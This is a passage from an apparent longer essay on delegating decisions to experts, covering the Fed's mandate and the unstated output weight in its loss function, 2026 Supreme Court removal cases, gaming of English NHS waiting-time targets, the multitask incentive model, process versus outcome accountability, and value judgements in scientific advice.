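In the United Kingdom, the Chancellor of the Exchequer sets an inflation target and the Bank of England chooses the interest rate. The US Congress has given the Federal Reserve (the Fed) a *dual mandate* of maximum employment and stable prices. The statute also includes moderate long-term interest rates, which people usually treat as a consequence of the other two. The law gives no figure for employment or inflation, and no rule for when the two goals conflict. The Fed itself chose 2% as its inflation goal in 2012.

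In slides for a Columbia University symposium, *Monetary Policy Independence, Governance and Policymaking*, former Fed governor Frederic Mishkin (2018) concluded that the law is so general that the Fed in effect sets its own goals, which he considered undesirable. Germany had a third arrangement, in which the Bundesbank had to protect the currency and to support the government's economic programme only where doing so did not conflict with that goal.

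A numerical target makes it easier to hold a central bank accountable, because anyone can see that 5% inflation is above a 2% target. But no central bank can move inflation instantly, so it has to decide how quickly to bring it back. In 1991 the Bundesbank knew that inflation was rising. Debelle and Fischer observe that raising short-term rates to, say, 15% would have prevented some of the inflation but caused a deeper fall in output. The bank chose to act more slowly. Two years later, in a recession, it could have cut rates faster to help the recovery but chose not to. Ranking price stability first did not determine how fast the bank should act in either case.

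### The weight that the target leaves out

Economists usually describe a central bank's aims with a *loss function*, a formula for how bad an outcome is. The bank tries to make the result as small as possible:

L = (inflation gap)² + λ(output gap)²

The inflation gap is the difference between inflation and its target. The output gap is the difference between what the economy produces and what it could sustainably produce. The formula squares both gaps, so a miss in either direction counts, and a two-point miss counts four times as much as a one-point miss. The weight on output relative to inflation is λ (lambda). If λ is 0, the bank ignores output, and if it is 1, the bank considers a one-point output gap exactly as bad as a one-point inflation gap.

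Suppose inflation is 3 points above target, and each 1% of output that the bank gives up lowers inflation by half a point. Giving up *x*% leaves an inflation gap of 3 − 0.5*x*, so

L = (3 − 0.5*x*)² + λ*x*²

The loss is smallest where its derivative is zero:

−(3 − 0.5*x*) + 2λ*x* = 0, which gives *x* = 3/(0.5 + 2λ)

| λ | Output given up (%) | Inflation gap left (points) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6 | 0 |
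| 0.25 | 3 | 1.5 |
| 1 | 1.2 | 2.4 |

All three rows have the same target and the same forecast. In an economy that produces £2 trillion a year, a bank with a λ of 0.25 would give up £36 billion more output than a bank with a λ of 1, and both could truthfully tell parliament that they were pursuing the target. The rate-setting committee's members supply λ, which no legislature has set, much as the investment manager supplies a weight on growth when his client never states one.

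In Britain, inflation stayed above target from mid-2010 to mid-2012. In *Central Bank Independence in Retrospect*, a review of twenty years of Bank of England independence, Debelle counts the episode as a success because people still expected low inflation and wage rises stayed small. He may be right, but under the same target the Bank could have brought inflation down sooner by accepting a weaker economy.

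An outsider can't easily work out λ from what the bank does, either. A bank that gives up 1.2% of output may have a λ of 1, as in the table, or it may have a λ of 0.25 and believe that each 1% of output given up lowers inflation by only about 0.1 points. In the second case, it stops early because fighting inflation achieves so little for the output lost. Someone who complains that the bank is too soft on inflation may therefore be disagreeing with its values or its forecast, the same ambiguity as in Robert McCoy's quarrel with his lawyer.

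Mishkin wants governments to set the objectives wherever they can, but he admits that some objectives are hard to quantify or have technical elements beyond the scope of politicians. For example, he writes that a government might set the inflation target but "cannot describe what weight to put on output ...".

Part of the problem is technical. Because workers anticipate broken promises, the best λ for a central bank is usually lower than the public's own, and calculating how much lower takes an economic model. In the model Debelle and Fischer use, the answer depends on how much the public dislikes inflation and how much it dislikes lost output. Someone has to tell economists both before they can do the calculation, and neither is a technical matter. How many people should lose their jobs to bring prices under control a year sooner is a value judgement by Herbert Simon's test.

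Politicians could also choose λ without using decimals. The bank's staff could show a parliamentary committee the three rows of the table, with the job losses filled in, and ask which it preferred. A committee that picked the middle row would have chosen a λ of 0.25 without needing to know what a loss function is. In an election year, however, the committee might pick the bottom row whatever it had said before, and independence was supposed to remove that temptation. A legislature could reduce this danger by setting its choice for several years at a time, as governments do with the inflation target.

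### The democratic criticism

In *Rethinking Central Bank Accountability in Uncertain Times*, Jacqueline Best compares a couple hoping to buy their first home with a retired couple living on savings, who will have opposite feelings about a cut in interest rates. She argues that the people who make such decisions need to be more accountable. Governments have given many central banks one narrow objective and kept few ways to punish them, so accountability consists mostly of publishing information. She thinks bankers answer more effectively to financial markets than to voters. When the Fed's chairman suggested in 2013 that it would soon buy fewer bonds, investors responded with a sell-off.

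Debelle thinks the complaint about "unelected bureaucrats" is misplaced. He argues that politicians set the goals of public policy in many fields and leave unelected officials to carry them out, and that the central bank likewise answers to the political process for achieving the goals it is given. This is a fair defence of a bank that pursues an inflation target set by others, but it does not cover λ, because politicians never gave the bank that part of its goal.

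Debelle also concedes that monetary policy has always had winners and losers. Exchange rates, for example, shift income between industries that trade abroad and those that do not. Since the financial crisis of 2008, some central banks have bought large quantities of bonds, which can raise the price of houses and other assets. He accepts that if these effects have grown, they can compromise the legitimacy of the instrument independence he defends.

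Best recommends more public debate about the bank's decisions and broader, more flexible objectives. Broader objectives would make the problem worse unless somebody also ranked them, since a bank with four goals has to choose three relative weights, while a bank with two goals chooses only one. Debate is more promising, because a governor who has to explain why she let unemployment rise must say something about how much she thinks it matters. Best also allows that results could justify weak democratic control if independent banks did much better than elected politicians would.

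### When an official does better than a politician

The argument about broken promises applies to monetary policy in particular. Alesina and Tabellini, in *Bureaucrats or Politicians?*, a paper from 2007, look for a more general reason to give a task to an unelected official. In their model, the result of a policy, *y*, depends on the policymaker's ability θ, his effort *a*, and luck ε:

*y* = θ + *a* + ε

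Nobody, including the policymaker, knows θ beforehand, and the public sees only *y*. Effort is a burden to him, and each extra unit adds a greater burden than the last.

The two kinds of policymaker differ in what they are trying to get. A top bureaucrat, such as a central bank governor, wants to look able, because a reputation for ability leads to good jobs later. Observers subtract from *y* the effort they expected of him, *a*ᵉ, and credit a fraction φ of the rest to his ability. Writing θ̄ for average ability and E for an expected value, his reward is

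R(bureaucrat) = (1 − φ)θ̄ + φ × E(*y* − *a*ᵉ), where φ = var(θ)/(var(θ) + var(ε))

The fraction φ is larger when people differ a lot in ability and luck matters little. A politician wants to be re-elected, and voters keep him if he does at least as well as they would expect of an average replacement:

R(politician) = Pr(*y* ≥ θ̄ + *a*ᵉ)

An extra unit of effort is worth φ to the bureaucrat. To the politician it is worth the increase in his chance of passing the threshold, which in equilibrium is 1/√(2π(var(θ) + var(ε))) if ability and luck follow bell curves. Let the variance of luck be 1 and the cost of effort *a*²/2, so that each man's effort equals the value he puts on one more unit:

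| Variance of ability | Bureaucrat's effort | Politician's effort |
|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0.20 | 0.36 |
| 4 | 0.80 | 0.18 |

A politician works harder than a bureaucrat when almost anyone could do the job, but less hard when ability varies widely. In the second case a good result is strong evidence of talent, so the bureaucrat gains more from producing one. The politician only needs to pass a threshold, and in that case a little extra effort seldom decides whether he does. Alesina and Tabellini expect ability to vary most in difficult tasks, and add that professional colleagues can judge technical work better than voters can. They attribute the bureaucrat's greater effort to a stronger incentive to seem clever, without assuming that he is cleverer than the politician.

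The argument changes when the policymaker must also divide benefits between people. Suppose he produces a cake of uncertain size and shares it among three voters. An average replacement would produce a cake of 6, so each voter would expect 2 from the replacement. The sitting politician needs only two votes. He gives half the cake to each of two voters and nothing to the third, so a cake of 4 is enough to keep him in office, and he can work less hard. The bureaucrat's reputation depends on the size of the whole cake, so he works as hard as before, but he has no incentive to divide it in any particular way.

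Whether voters prefer a bureaucrat or a politician to divide a cake among three of them depends on whether society can write the instructions beforehand. If it can order the bureaucrat to give each voter a third, and trust him to do it, voters who dislike risk will prefer him. If he divides the cake arbitrarily, they may prefer the politician, who has to satisfy a majority. Alesina and Tabellini cite India, where an independent commission shares out revenue among the states by criteria set in advance, such as poverty. Another study found that this commission's transfers matched the stated aims of fairness better than those of a second commission that included politicians.

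In this model, central banking is a good candidate for delegation if it is mainly technical. In an earlier draft, Alesina and Tabellini (2004) claimed that monetary policy has fewer distributional consequences than taxing and spending, though a footnote mentions debtors and creditors. They thought most people would agree that the bank should control inflation "with some room for output stabilization". But λ is the size of that room, and nothing in the instruction to divide the cake into thirds corresponds to it.

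The model also takes the goal as given. Except in the cake example, everyone wants more *y*, and the measure that determines the bureaucrat's reputation is the same as the public's welfare. Someone must define that measure in advance, so in monetary policy someone must already have chosen λ. If the measure left out part of what the public wants, the bureaucrat would have a reason to neglect that part, as happened with English hospital targets. Alesina and Tabellini also leave out the bureaucrat's sense of duty and assume that his future employers judge him by the public's standard. A governor who hopes to work for an investment firm might care more about bondholders' views on inflation. The model can explain why an official might work hard to minimise L, but it gives no reason to let him decide what L contains.

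### Dismissal and stated goals

On 29 June 2026 the U.S. Supreme Court decided two cases about when a president may dismiss members of independent agencies. In *Trump v. Slaughter* (2026), it ruled six to three that Congress may not protect members of the Federal Trade Commission, which polices monopolies and unfair business practices, from dismissal at will. Chief Justice John Roberts wrote that the president must be able to remove subordinates who exercise his power, because only then "can they remain accountable to the President" and, through him, to the people (quoted in the Los Angeles Times, *Supreme Court*). Justice Sonia Sotomayor argued in dissent that neither Congress nor the Constitution had given a president so much power.

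Accountability through removal doesn't need a stated goal. A president who can dismiss a commissioner for any reason can judge her by any standard, including one he chooses after she has acted. He can dismiss her for pursuing the wrong end as well as for pursuing the right one badly. This is close to what Jeremy Waldron calls agent accountability. A governor with a numerical target is accountable in a more forensic sense, because the standard exists before anyone judges her by it. New Zealand's 1989 law combined the two by making the governor directly accountable for any failure to achieve price stability and allowing the government to dismiss him for it.

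The second case, *Trump v. Cook* (2026), concerned Lisa Cook, one of the Fed's seven governors, who serve 14-year terms and whom the president may remove only "for cause". In August 2025 President Trump tried to dismiss her over an allegation of mortgage fraud, the first such attempt in the Fed's 111-year history. The Court voted five to four to leave her in office while she contests the dismissal, because Trump had not given her proper notice or a chance to answer. Roberts again wrote for the majority. He set a "substantial threshold" for cause without defining it fully, and wrote that a court should ask whether the alleged conduct makes the governor unfit or whether the president just wants a "more congenial" replacement.

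Without this protection, a president who wanted lower interest rates could look for an old mistake in a governor's paperwork as grounds to replace her with someone who cared more about output. He would then be choosing λ through his appointments to the board. Roberts saw a danger even if no one is dismissed, because a governor who knew that any misstep could become a pretext for removal would have that in mind when she voted.

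The protection leaves Americans with little formal control over how the Fed weighs its goals. The president cannot dismiss a governor for her views on monetary policy, and Congress has not told her how to weigh jobs against prices. She still has to explain her decisions, because the Fed reports to Congress, which can change the law. For Waldron, having to explain them is enough to make her accountable. Even Mark Bovens, who thinks accountability requires possible consequences, could point to Congress's power to change the law. Debelle and Fischer thought the Fed was more accountable than the Bundesbank but still needed a clearer mandate.

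The Court based the Fed's independence on history, not on the claim that Congress sets the goals and the Fed only the means. The first Congress put a national bank beyond presidential control, and the majority held that the Fed continues that tradition of keeping monetary policy free from political interference. Justice Amy Coney Barrett saw a "serious tension" with *Slaughter*, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Cook and For-Cause Removal of Federal Reserve Governors* (2026). The Fed also supervises commercial banks, and the law firm Jones Day says in *SCOTUS Except for Federal Reserve Board For-Cause Removal Provisions Governing Independent Agencies* (2026) that it remains unclear how much executive power the Fed may exercise while its governors are protected from removal without cause.

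The justices did not decide whether Trump had cause to remove Cook. They left the facts to the lower courts, which had not yet established them as of 6 July 2026, according to the Congressional Research Service. Trump responded to the ruling by promising "appropriate action immediately", Democracy Docket reported in *Shattering decades of precedent, Supreme Court expands Trump's dismissal powers*.

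## English hospital targets: judging performance against a fixed measure

New Zealand's government could dismiss its central bank governor for failing to keep prices stable. In the early 2000s the British government applied the same idea to the National Health Service (NHS) in England, where managers could lose their jobs if too many patients waited too long.

From 2001 the Department of Health published yearly ratings, from zero to three stars, for NHS *trusts*, the public bodies that run groups of hospitals, ambulance services and other parts of the NHS. Bevan and Hood (2006), in *What's Measured Is What Matters*, call the regime "targets and terror". Each rating combined about 50 kinds of targets, a few of which counted as "key". High-scoring trusts gained more freedom from central control, while their low-scoring neighbours suffered public shaming and their managers risked the sack. By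 the middle of the decade the regime covered about 600 organisations. The last set of stars came out in July 2005, according to Bevan and Hood (2006), in *Have targets improved performance in the English NHS?*

Two of the best-known limits applied to emergencies. Accident and emergency (A&E) departments had to admit, transfer or discharge patients within four hours of arrival. Ambulance crews had to reach 75% of immediately life-threatening ("Category A") calls within eight minutes. The government also set a maximum wait for planned hospital treatment, which it cut in steps from 18 months to six.

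### Shorter waits

Recorded performance improved fast. In 2002, 23% of patients spent more than four hours in A&E, and by the spring of 2004 only 5.3% did. The ambulance target had existed since 1996, yet in 1999–2000 some trusts reached only 40% of their Category A calls in time. In 2002–03 the same target became a key target for the star ratings, so managers had more to lose by missing it. By the end of that year, even the worst trust reached nearly 70% of these calls in time.

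The government was also spending more on the NHS, so some of the improvement might have happened without the targets. Propper, Sutton and colleagues (2008), in *Incentives and Targets in Hospital Care*, used Scotland as a comparison. England and Scotland had a common health policy until 1999, when Scotland took control of its own and chose not to adopt the target regime. They subtracted the change in Scottish waits from the change in English waits, assuming that both would have changed by the same amount without the targets.

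By this estimate, the regime shortened the average wait for planned treatment by 13 days. The 90th-percentile wait, which only one patient in ten exceeds, fell by 55 days, while the shortest waits grew by about a day. English hospitals also admitted 11% more planned patients than they would have without the regime, and they did so without taking fewer emergency cases or sending people home sooner. The death rate within 30 days of admission fell by 0.33 percentage points relative to Scotland's, from an average of about 1.7%.

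Propper and colleagues found some manipulation. Hospitals at greater risk of missing the target suspended more patients from the waiting list, which stopped the clock, and removed more of them altogether. This can be legitimate, for instance if a patient is too ill for surgery. The researchers thought the suspensions and removals were probably either good housekeeping or too rare to affect the overall results, but their quality measures covered only treated patients, which left out anyone wrongly removed from the list. The size of the improvement is also uncertain. *Did 'Targets and Terror' Reduce Waiting Times in England for Hospital Care?* (Propper, Sutton and colleagues, 2008) compares England with Scotland, and the result depends on whether one uses published or unpublished data, though long waits became rarer in England in both datasets.

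### The four-hour limit and deaths

The four-hour limit stayed in force after the star ratings ended. By 2011–12 the government required hospitals to meet it for 95% of patients. A hospital that fell short in any week paid a fine of about $300 for each patient who exceeded the limit, twice what it earned from an average patient. Gruber, Hoe and Stoye (2019), in *Saving Lives by Tying Hands*, studied 24.7 million visits to English emergency departments between April 2011 and March 2013 to see how this pressure affected patients.

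The limit applied to the whole country, so the researchers had no comparison group and worked from the pattern of departure times. A great many patients left the department just before four hours. The researchers fitted a smooth curve to the waits that the limit was unlikely to have affected, those under three hours or over about six and a half, and used it to estimate when the other patients would have left without the limit. They concluded that the limit shortened affected patients' stays by 21 minutes on average. For patients who left before four hours but would otherwise have stayed longer than that, the average reduction was 59 minutes.

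They then compared deaths among people who left between three and four hours with the number expected for that mix of patients. Mortality within 30 days was 14%, or about 0.4 percentage points, lower than expected. The effect faded to 3% after a year. *The four-hour NHS waiting time target saves lives*, an Institute for Fiscal Studies article based on an earlier version of the paper, puts this at around 15,000 fewer deaths in 2012–13.

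Doctors also admitted 12% more of the affected patients to a ward. Most of these extra admissions seem to have been a way to meet the time limit, since the patients received no detectable extra treatment there. Gruber and colleagues compared groups of patients to find out whether the shorter waits or the admissions had saved lives. The limit shortened waits more for people with severe diagnoses, and it also reduced their deaths more. When the wards were crowded, it produced fewer extra admissions but saved just as many lives. Both comparisons suggest that the shorter waits saved lives, not the admissions.

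The estimate assumes that doctors did not choose healthier patients to hurry through. The hurried patients were about the same age as the others and as likely to have come by ambulance. Their medical histories were slightly worse, which would make any benefit look smaller. Hospital records may still miss differences that a doctor can see. The estimate also describes what would happen if the limit disappeared while staff and computer systems stayed the same. It does not measure the effect of the government's introduction of the limit in 2004 or of the star ratings.

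### Three ways a target can fail

People choose a measure because it correlates with something they want, but the correlation may disappear once people's jobs depend on the measure. The economist Charles Goodhart described this problem when writing about British attempts to control inflation through targets for the money supply. *Goodhart's law* is that any regularity in the statistics "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed on it for control purposes". The law describes a tendency, so a measure can remain useful under pressure. English hospitals had been under pressure to meet the four-hour limit for years when Gruber and colleagues studied it, and shorter waits were still associated with fewer deaths.

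Reported figures are sometimes false. Inspectors found that a third of ambulance trusts had "corrected" response times to bring them under eight minutes. In uncorrected records, the number of responses declined unevenly from one minute to the next, but the corrected records had a spike at eight minutes, which strongly implied that staff had reclassified responses that took between eight and nine minutes. In 2004–05, A&E departments reported that 96% of patients left within four hours, but only 77% of patients in a survey said they had. Patients can misjudge how long they waited, so dishonesty may not explain the whole gap. Gruber and colleagues checked the last digits of waiting times recorded several years later and concluded that hospitals had probably miscoded fewer than 1% of them.

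Nobody systematically audited the figures behind the star ratings, although many came from the trusts under assessment. Bevan and Hood therefore cannot say how common cheating was. They suggest that ministers may have preferred not to investigate, since an audit could have undermined the good results they were reporting. However, falsified data does not discredit the goal, and an auditor with no stake in the result can help reduce falsification.

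A hospital can also report its figures accurately but neglect care that nobody measures. One eye department met the target for new patients by cancelling and delaying follow-up appointments, which the target did not cover. As a result, 25 patients lost their sight over two years, and that is probably an undercount.

Stafford Hospital, run by the Mid Staffordshire trust, is the most notorious case of neglect in an English hospital of the period. *Independent Inquiry into care provided by Mid Staffordshire NHS Foundation Trust* (Francis, 2010) gathered evidence about the hospital's care between 2005 and 2009. Of the 33 cases the inquiry heard in person, 22 involved serious complaints about help with using the toilet. Nurses left patients in soiled sheets, and some families took the sheets home to wash. About half of the patients and families who testified had trouble getting suitable food and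 drink, and staff sometimes put meals out of reach and later took them away untouched. A target for A&E waiting times would not measure any of these failures.

Francis more often traced these failures to a shortage of staff than to uncaring nurses. His second inquiry, which reported in 2013, blamed them partly on the trust's focus on meeting waiting-time targets, balancing its budget and becoming a more independent "foundation trust". An inquiry into a single trust cannot separate the effect of the targets from the effects of budget pressure and staff cuts, and other trusts worked under the same targets. The inquiry is good evidence that a hospital can become very bad in ways its targets do not measure, but weaker evidence that the targets caused the decline.

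Even when records are honest and nothing else is neglected, the measure may not match the end. Ambulance trusts sorted calls so differently that Category A made up less than 10% of emergency calls in some and more than 50% in others. As a result, some patients in urgent need waited behind less serious cases in Category A. A crew could reach every Category A call on time and still go to a less urgent patient first.

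The four-hour limit has a similar flaw, because a patient who stays for four hours and ten minutes counts the same as one who stays for nine. Once a patient has passed the limit, the hospital improves its score by attending first to someone who has not. Yet Jones and colleagues (2022) studied more than 5 million patients in England and found that those who waited over five hours for admission were more likely to die within 30 days. Scimex's *When emergency department wait times exceed 5 hours, more people die* gives their estimate as one extra death for every 82 patients delayed by six to eight hours. The study was observational, so the conditions that cause delays may explain part of the link.

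Black (2022), in *Long delays to admission in emergency departments cause higher mortality*, used this finding to defend the limit when NHS England planned to abolish it. The evidence supports penalising long waits, but it would better support a measure that also counted the hours after the fourth. Medical practice can also change after a target is set. The King's Fund's *What does the NHS England review of waiting times mean* points out that A&E departments now investigate some patients at length and send them home, instead of admitting them overnight as they once would have. These patients may get better care but stay in A&E longer than the limit allows.

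### Why a reward draws effort away

In 1991 the economists Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom published the *multitask model*, which explains neglect without assuming that anyone is dishonest or lazy. In it, an agent divides effort among several tasks, and the principal can measure only some of them.

Suppose hospital staff put *s* units of effort into speed, which the government measures, and *c* units into care, which it does not. They take pride in both, and each unit is worth 6 to them. A unit of speed also brings them a reward *r*, such as a better chance of keeping their jobs. Work is tiring, and effort on one task makes effort on the other more tiring:

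payoff to staff = (6 + *r*)*s* + 6*c* − (½*s*² + ½*c*² + ½*sc*)

They increase each kind of effort until one more unit would cost them as much as it brings in:

6 + *r* = *s* + ½*c* and 6 = *c* + ½*s*

Solving the two equations gives *s* = 4 + (4/3)*r* and *c* = 4 − (2/3)*r*.

| Reward for speed (*r*) | Speed (*s*) | Care (*c*) | Benefit to patients if care counts equally (*s* + *c*) | Benefit if care counts three times as much (*s* + 3*c*) |
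|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4 | 4 | 8 | 16 |
| 3 | 8 | 2 | 10 | 14 |
| 6 | 12 | 0 | 12 | 12 |

As the reward rises, the staff work harder and still value care as much as before. But patients lose one unit of care for every two units of speed gained. The reward helps patients if a unit of care is worth less than two units of speed, and harms them if it is worth more. The government sees only the figures for speed, so the reward always looks like a success.

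The harm comes from the term ½*sc*, which makes the tasks compete. Without it, staff would put 6 units into care whatever they earned for speed. If the term had the opposite sign, so that quick work made good care easier, a reward for speed would increase both. This may be partly true of emergency medicine, where a quick diagnosis is often a large part of good care, and it would help explain why the four-hour limit could save lives. In the eye department, the tasks competed because new patients and follow-up patients needed the same doctors.

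Weak incentives are therefore better when the unmeasured work is important, competes with the measured work, and would get done reasonably well without a reward. Holmström and Milgrom showed that a fixed wage can even be best when the principal can measure one of the tasks perfectly. This result depends on pride, because if the 6 in the example were 0, staff without a reward would do nothing. An employer can sometimes also divide the jobs, giving strong incentives to people with measurable work and weak ones to the others. The eye department, for example, could have protected some doctors' time for follow-ups.

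Targets may change the pride that the example treats as fixed. Bevan and Hood fear that honest managers will learn to cheat when they see cheats getting high star ratings. Propper and colleagues suggest that the waiting-time targets may instead have given staff a shared mission, because almost everyone agreed that patients were waiting too long.

### Judging how people decide

A principal who distrusts the figures could judge how the agent made her decisions. Psychologists call this *process accountability*, as opposed to *outcome accountability*, which judges people by their results. American courts use something like process accountability when they ask whether a defence lawyer's work was reasonable. Process accountability is fairer to an investment manager who chose carefully just before a crash, and it might reveal things that a target leaves out.

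Early experiments favoured accountability for procedure. In *Effects of Procedural and Outcome Accountability on Judgment Quality* (1996), Karen Siegel-Jacobs and Frank Yates asked people to estimate probabilities, telling some that they would have to justify their procedure and others that only their accuracy would count. Those who expected to justify their procedure tended to be better calibrated, meaning that the things they called 70% likely were true closer to 70% of the time. Being answerable for accuracy alone did not help and tended to make the estimates noisier. Itamar Simonson and Barry Staw had found in 1992 that people who expected to explain how they made a decision were less inclined to put more money into a failing product.

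Jennifer Lerner and Philip Tetlock reviewed this kind of research in *Accounting for the Effects of Accountability* (1999) and concluded that accountability encourages careful, self-critical thought only under special conditions. People need to know that they will have to explain themselves before they make up their minds. Their audience should be well informed, have a legitimate reason for asking, and care about accuracy and about how they reached their view. They should also not know what the audience thinks, because people who do tend to go along with it. Hospital managers under the star ratings knew what the minister wanted to hear. More thought can even make a judgement worse, since people who are anxious to be thorough may give weight to irrelevant details.

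Later experiments were more favorable to outcome accountability. Bart de Langhe, Stijn van Osselaer and Berend Wierenga, in *The Effects of Process and Outcome Accountability on Judgment Process and Performance* (2011), had people predict a result from several clues. Process accountability helped when each clue added a fixed amount to the answer. It lost this advantage when the meaning of one clue depended on another, as a symptom may mean different things in a child and an old man. People often judge such cases by their resemblance to earlier ones, and having to justify a method did not improve those judgments.

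In a much longer test, Welton Chang, Pavel Atanasov and colleagues randomly assigned more than a thousand forecasters to different kinds of accountability in a ten-month tournament (*Accountability and Adaptive Performance under Uncertainty*, 2017). Forecasters held accountable for their accuracy did better than those held accountable for their reasoning, and the gap grew with time. However, the reasoning group shared knowledge that was more useful to other people. The accuracy results may differ from those of the early experiments because the tournament lasted long enough for people to learn from their mistakes.

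All these experiments had an undisputed goal, usually accuracy. They can help a principal decide how to get better judgements from an agent, but they did not test whether asking about the process exposes a badly chosen end. That probably depends on the questions. An inspector who asks how an eye department decides whom to see may well hear about the follow-ups. But a checklist is another target, and the staff can learn to meet it by producing good paperwork.

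Bevan and Hood would keep targets but make it harder to predict what inspectors will measure and when, audit the data properly, and send people to visit hospitals. They think a visit might have exposed the high death rate in children's heart surgery at Bristol in the 1990s even if statistics alone had not, since the staff were distressed about what was happening.

### What a target can hold a manager to

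A target works best for a result that the manager can influence and somebody else can check. Nuffield Trust's *Improving access to treatment* (2024) reports that the English NHS was missing nine of its eleven waiting-time targets in June 2024. The trust, a health think tank, wants fewer targets, based on how much care the NHS can provide. National Health Executive's *New research lays waiting time target failures bare* reports that the NHS had not met the A&E target since 2015. When a whole service misses a target for that long, a manager's failure to meet it is poor evidence that she is bad at her job, because she may have too few beds.

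Meeting every target is also limited evidence that she is good at her job. When researchers compared star ratings with the quality of adult intensive care, they found no relationship. A clinic could be dreadful in a three-star trust or excellent in one with no stars. The rating also could not show whether ministers had chosen the right things to measure, because it only measured performance against their choices.

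Ministers should answer for what the target left out, as the separation view holds, because they chose to count new eye patients and not returning ones. But whoever cancelled the follow-up appointments is also morally responsible, because that person controlled the appointment schedule and was in a position to know why those patients needed to come back. This is true even though the trust's star rating would have suffered if a first appointment was late but not if a patient went blind.

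## Scientific advisers: value judgements inside technical questions

The ministers who chose the hospital targets were acting for voters, most of whom know little about running hospitals. The philosopher Thomas Christiano thinks this ignorance is compatible with democracy as long as citizens choose the aims of their society and leave officials and experts to find the means. Christiano (2015) writes in *Democracy, Public Equality and the Modern State* that citizens are then "in the driver's seat".

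According to *Christiano's Deliberative Expertism and Choice Architecture* (Ivanković, 2015), Christiano's "aims" include everything citizens value for its own sake and the trade-offs between those values. Voters who want both clean air and cheap electricity must therefore decide how much of one they would give up for the other. They mostly do this by choosing between packages of aims that parties and civic groups put together, and a party that ignores what people care about risks its future.

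Christiano treats expertise about means differently from expertise about aims. Judging an economic policy well takes years of training, and most citizens have full-time jobs that leave little time for it. He allows that some people may be wiser than others about what matters in life, and that individuals can recognise them. But citizens disagree so much about values that they share no public standard for identifying a moral expert. A government that gave some people extra power over aims would publicly favour their interests over everyone else's.

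Experts might quietly pursue aims of their own. To prevent this, Christiano relies on four safeguards, which he calls solidarity, overlapping knowledge, competition and sanctions. Solidarity means roughly that a party's experts share the outlook of the people they serve. Overlapping knowledge means that an economist can explain much of her reasoning to a policy analyst, who explains what he understands to a politician or a specialist journalist, who explains it to voters. Competition gives rival experts a reason to look for mistakes, and sanctions penalise those mistakes.

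At first Christiano thought it was enough that the system pursued the citizens' aims, whether or not citizens could tell that it did. A fellow philosopher, Snježana Prijić-Samaržija, persuaded him that citizens also need reasonable confidence that it does. He now thinks the same safeguards can provide this confidence, because other experts will raise the alarm if the science behind a party's policy becomes seriously deficient.

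Jason Brennan, a philosopher who thinks most voters know too little to govern well, is not convinced by Christiano's view. In Bleeding Heart Libertarians' *Values-Only Voting?* he compares Christiano's citizens to a yacht owner who names the destination and lets the captain sail. An owner who cannot sail can still tell whether he has arrived in Bermuda or Haiti, but voters have no such check. If they elect a Full Employment Party and unemployment has doubled four years later, the party may have failed, or any other policy may have been worse, and voters lack the social science to tell which. A hospital manager is similarly hard to judge when the whole health service is short of beds.

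Christiano's alarm is a partial answer. Voters can notice that economists of every party think the government has been foolish, even if they don't understand unemployment policy themselves. But when economists disagree with each other, voters get no clear warning, and Christiano accepts that citizens cannot judge many of those disputes.

Brennan also doubts that citizens are competent to choose aims, since bias and lack of incentive affect their thinking about values as much as about facts. Christiano could grant this. He leaves aims to citizens because nobody else has a better public claim to choose them, which may be true even if they choose badly. Brennan's last objection, that choosing aims requires factual knowledge, is harder to answer. Parties campaign on goals such as protecting the environment or raising economic growth, and a voter can't sensibly choose between those without knowing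 how much of one she would lose by pursuing the other. Philosophers of science have spent seventy years on the reverse problem, that experts make value judgements in settling factual questions.

### How much evidence is enough

Rudner (1953), in *The Scientist Qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments*, thought the usual arguments against neutral science were weak. Critics had pointed out that scientists choose which problems to study and bring their prejudices into the laboratory. Defenders could reply that the choice of a problem comes before the research, and that a good scientist tries to keep her prejudices out of it. Rudner wanted to find a value judgement that she has to make however well she does her job:

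1. Scientists accept and reject hypotheses as part of their work.
2. Evidence never completely proves a hypothesis.
3. A scientist who accepts a hypothesis must therefore decide that the evidence is strong enough.
4. How strong it needs to be depends on how bad, morally, a mistake would be.
5. Scientists therefore make value judgements as part of their work.

Before acting, we want to be very sure that a drug does not contain a lethal amount of a toxic ingredient, but we can be less sure that a batch of belt buckles is sound. Rudner wondered how sure the Manhattan Project's scientists had needed to be, before they set off the first atomic bomb, that it would not start an uncontrollable chain reaction.

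Statistics has the same gap. Many researchers test for an effect at the 5% level, so when there is no effect, they will wrongly report one about one time in twenty. The 5% figure is a convention and doesn't follow from the mathematics. Philosophers call the risk of wrongly accepting or rejecting a hypothesis *inductive risk*.

Suppose a minister asks a scientific adviser whether a pesticide harms farm workers, and she thinks the probability that it does is *p*. If the government bans a harmless pesticide, farmers lose a useful product. Call the cost of this false alarm *a*. If the government leaves a harmful one on sale, workers fall ill, and the cost of this missed harm is *b*. Both costs measure how much worse the mistake is than the right decision would have been, so the right decision costs nothing:

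expected cost of a ban = (1 − *p*) × *a*

expected cost of no ban = *p* × *b*

A ban is better when (1 − *p*)*a* is less than *pb*. Adding *pa* to both sides gives *a* < *p*(*a* + *b*), so the government should act if

*p* > *a*/(*a* + *b*)

Only the ratio of the two costs matters. Let *p* be 0.15:

| Missed harm relative to false alarm (*b*/*a*) | Threshold for a ban | Advice when *p* = 0.15 |
|---|---|---|
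| 9 | 0.10 | Ban it |
| 3 | 0.25 | Leave it on sale |

The evidence is the same in both rows. Two toxicologists could agree about every experiment and still disagree about whether to call the pesticide "unsafe", because one considers a missed harm nine times as bad as a needless ban and the other three times. The advice changes when the ratio passes about 5.7. If the adviser says only that the pesticide is unsafe, the minister cannot see which ratio she used, so he cannot tell that she has made part of his decision for him.

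### Reporting only the probability

The philosopher Richard Jeffrey agreed that accepting a hypothesis takes a value judgement. In *Valuation and Acceptance of Scientific Hypotheses* (1956), he concluded that scientists should assign probabilities to hypotheses instead of accepting them. On this view, the adviser should report a probability of 0.15, and the minister should supply the ratio. The threshold above follows from Jeffrey's rule of choosing the option with the best expected result.

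His main reason is that people use one finding for many decisions. In his example, the hypothesis is that a batch of polio vaccine contains no live virus, and a doctor might want the batch for children while a vet might want it for pet monkeys. We can illustrate this with invented numbers, starting with a 0.02 chance of live virus. If the doctor thinks that using a bad batch would be 999 times as bad as wasting a good one, she should throw away any batch whose chance of live virus is above 0.001, including this one. A vet whose ratio is 9 has a threshold of 0.1 and should use it. A scientist who declares the batch safe or unsafe therefore gives one of them bad advice. Always applying the strictest standard doesn't solve this, because the vet would then throw away vaccine he ought to use.

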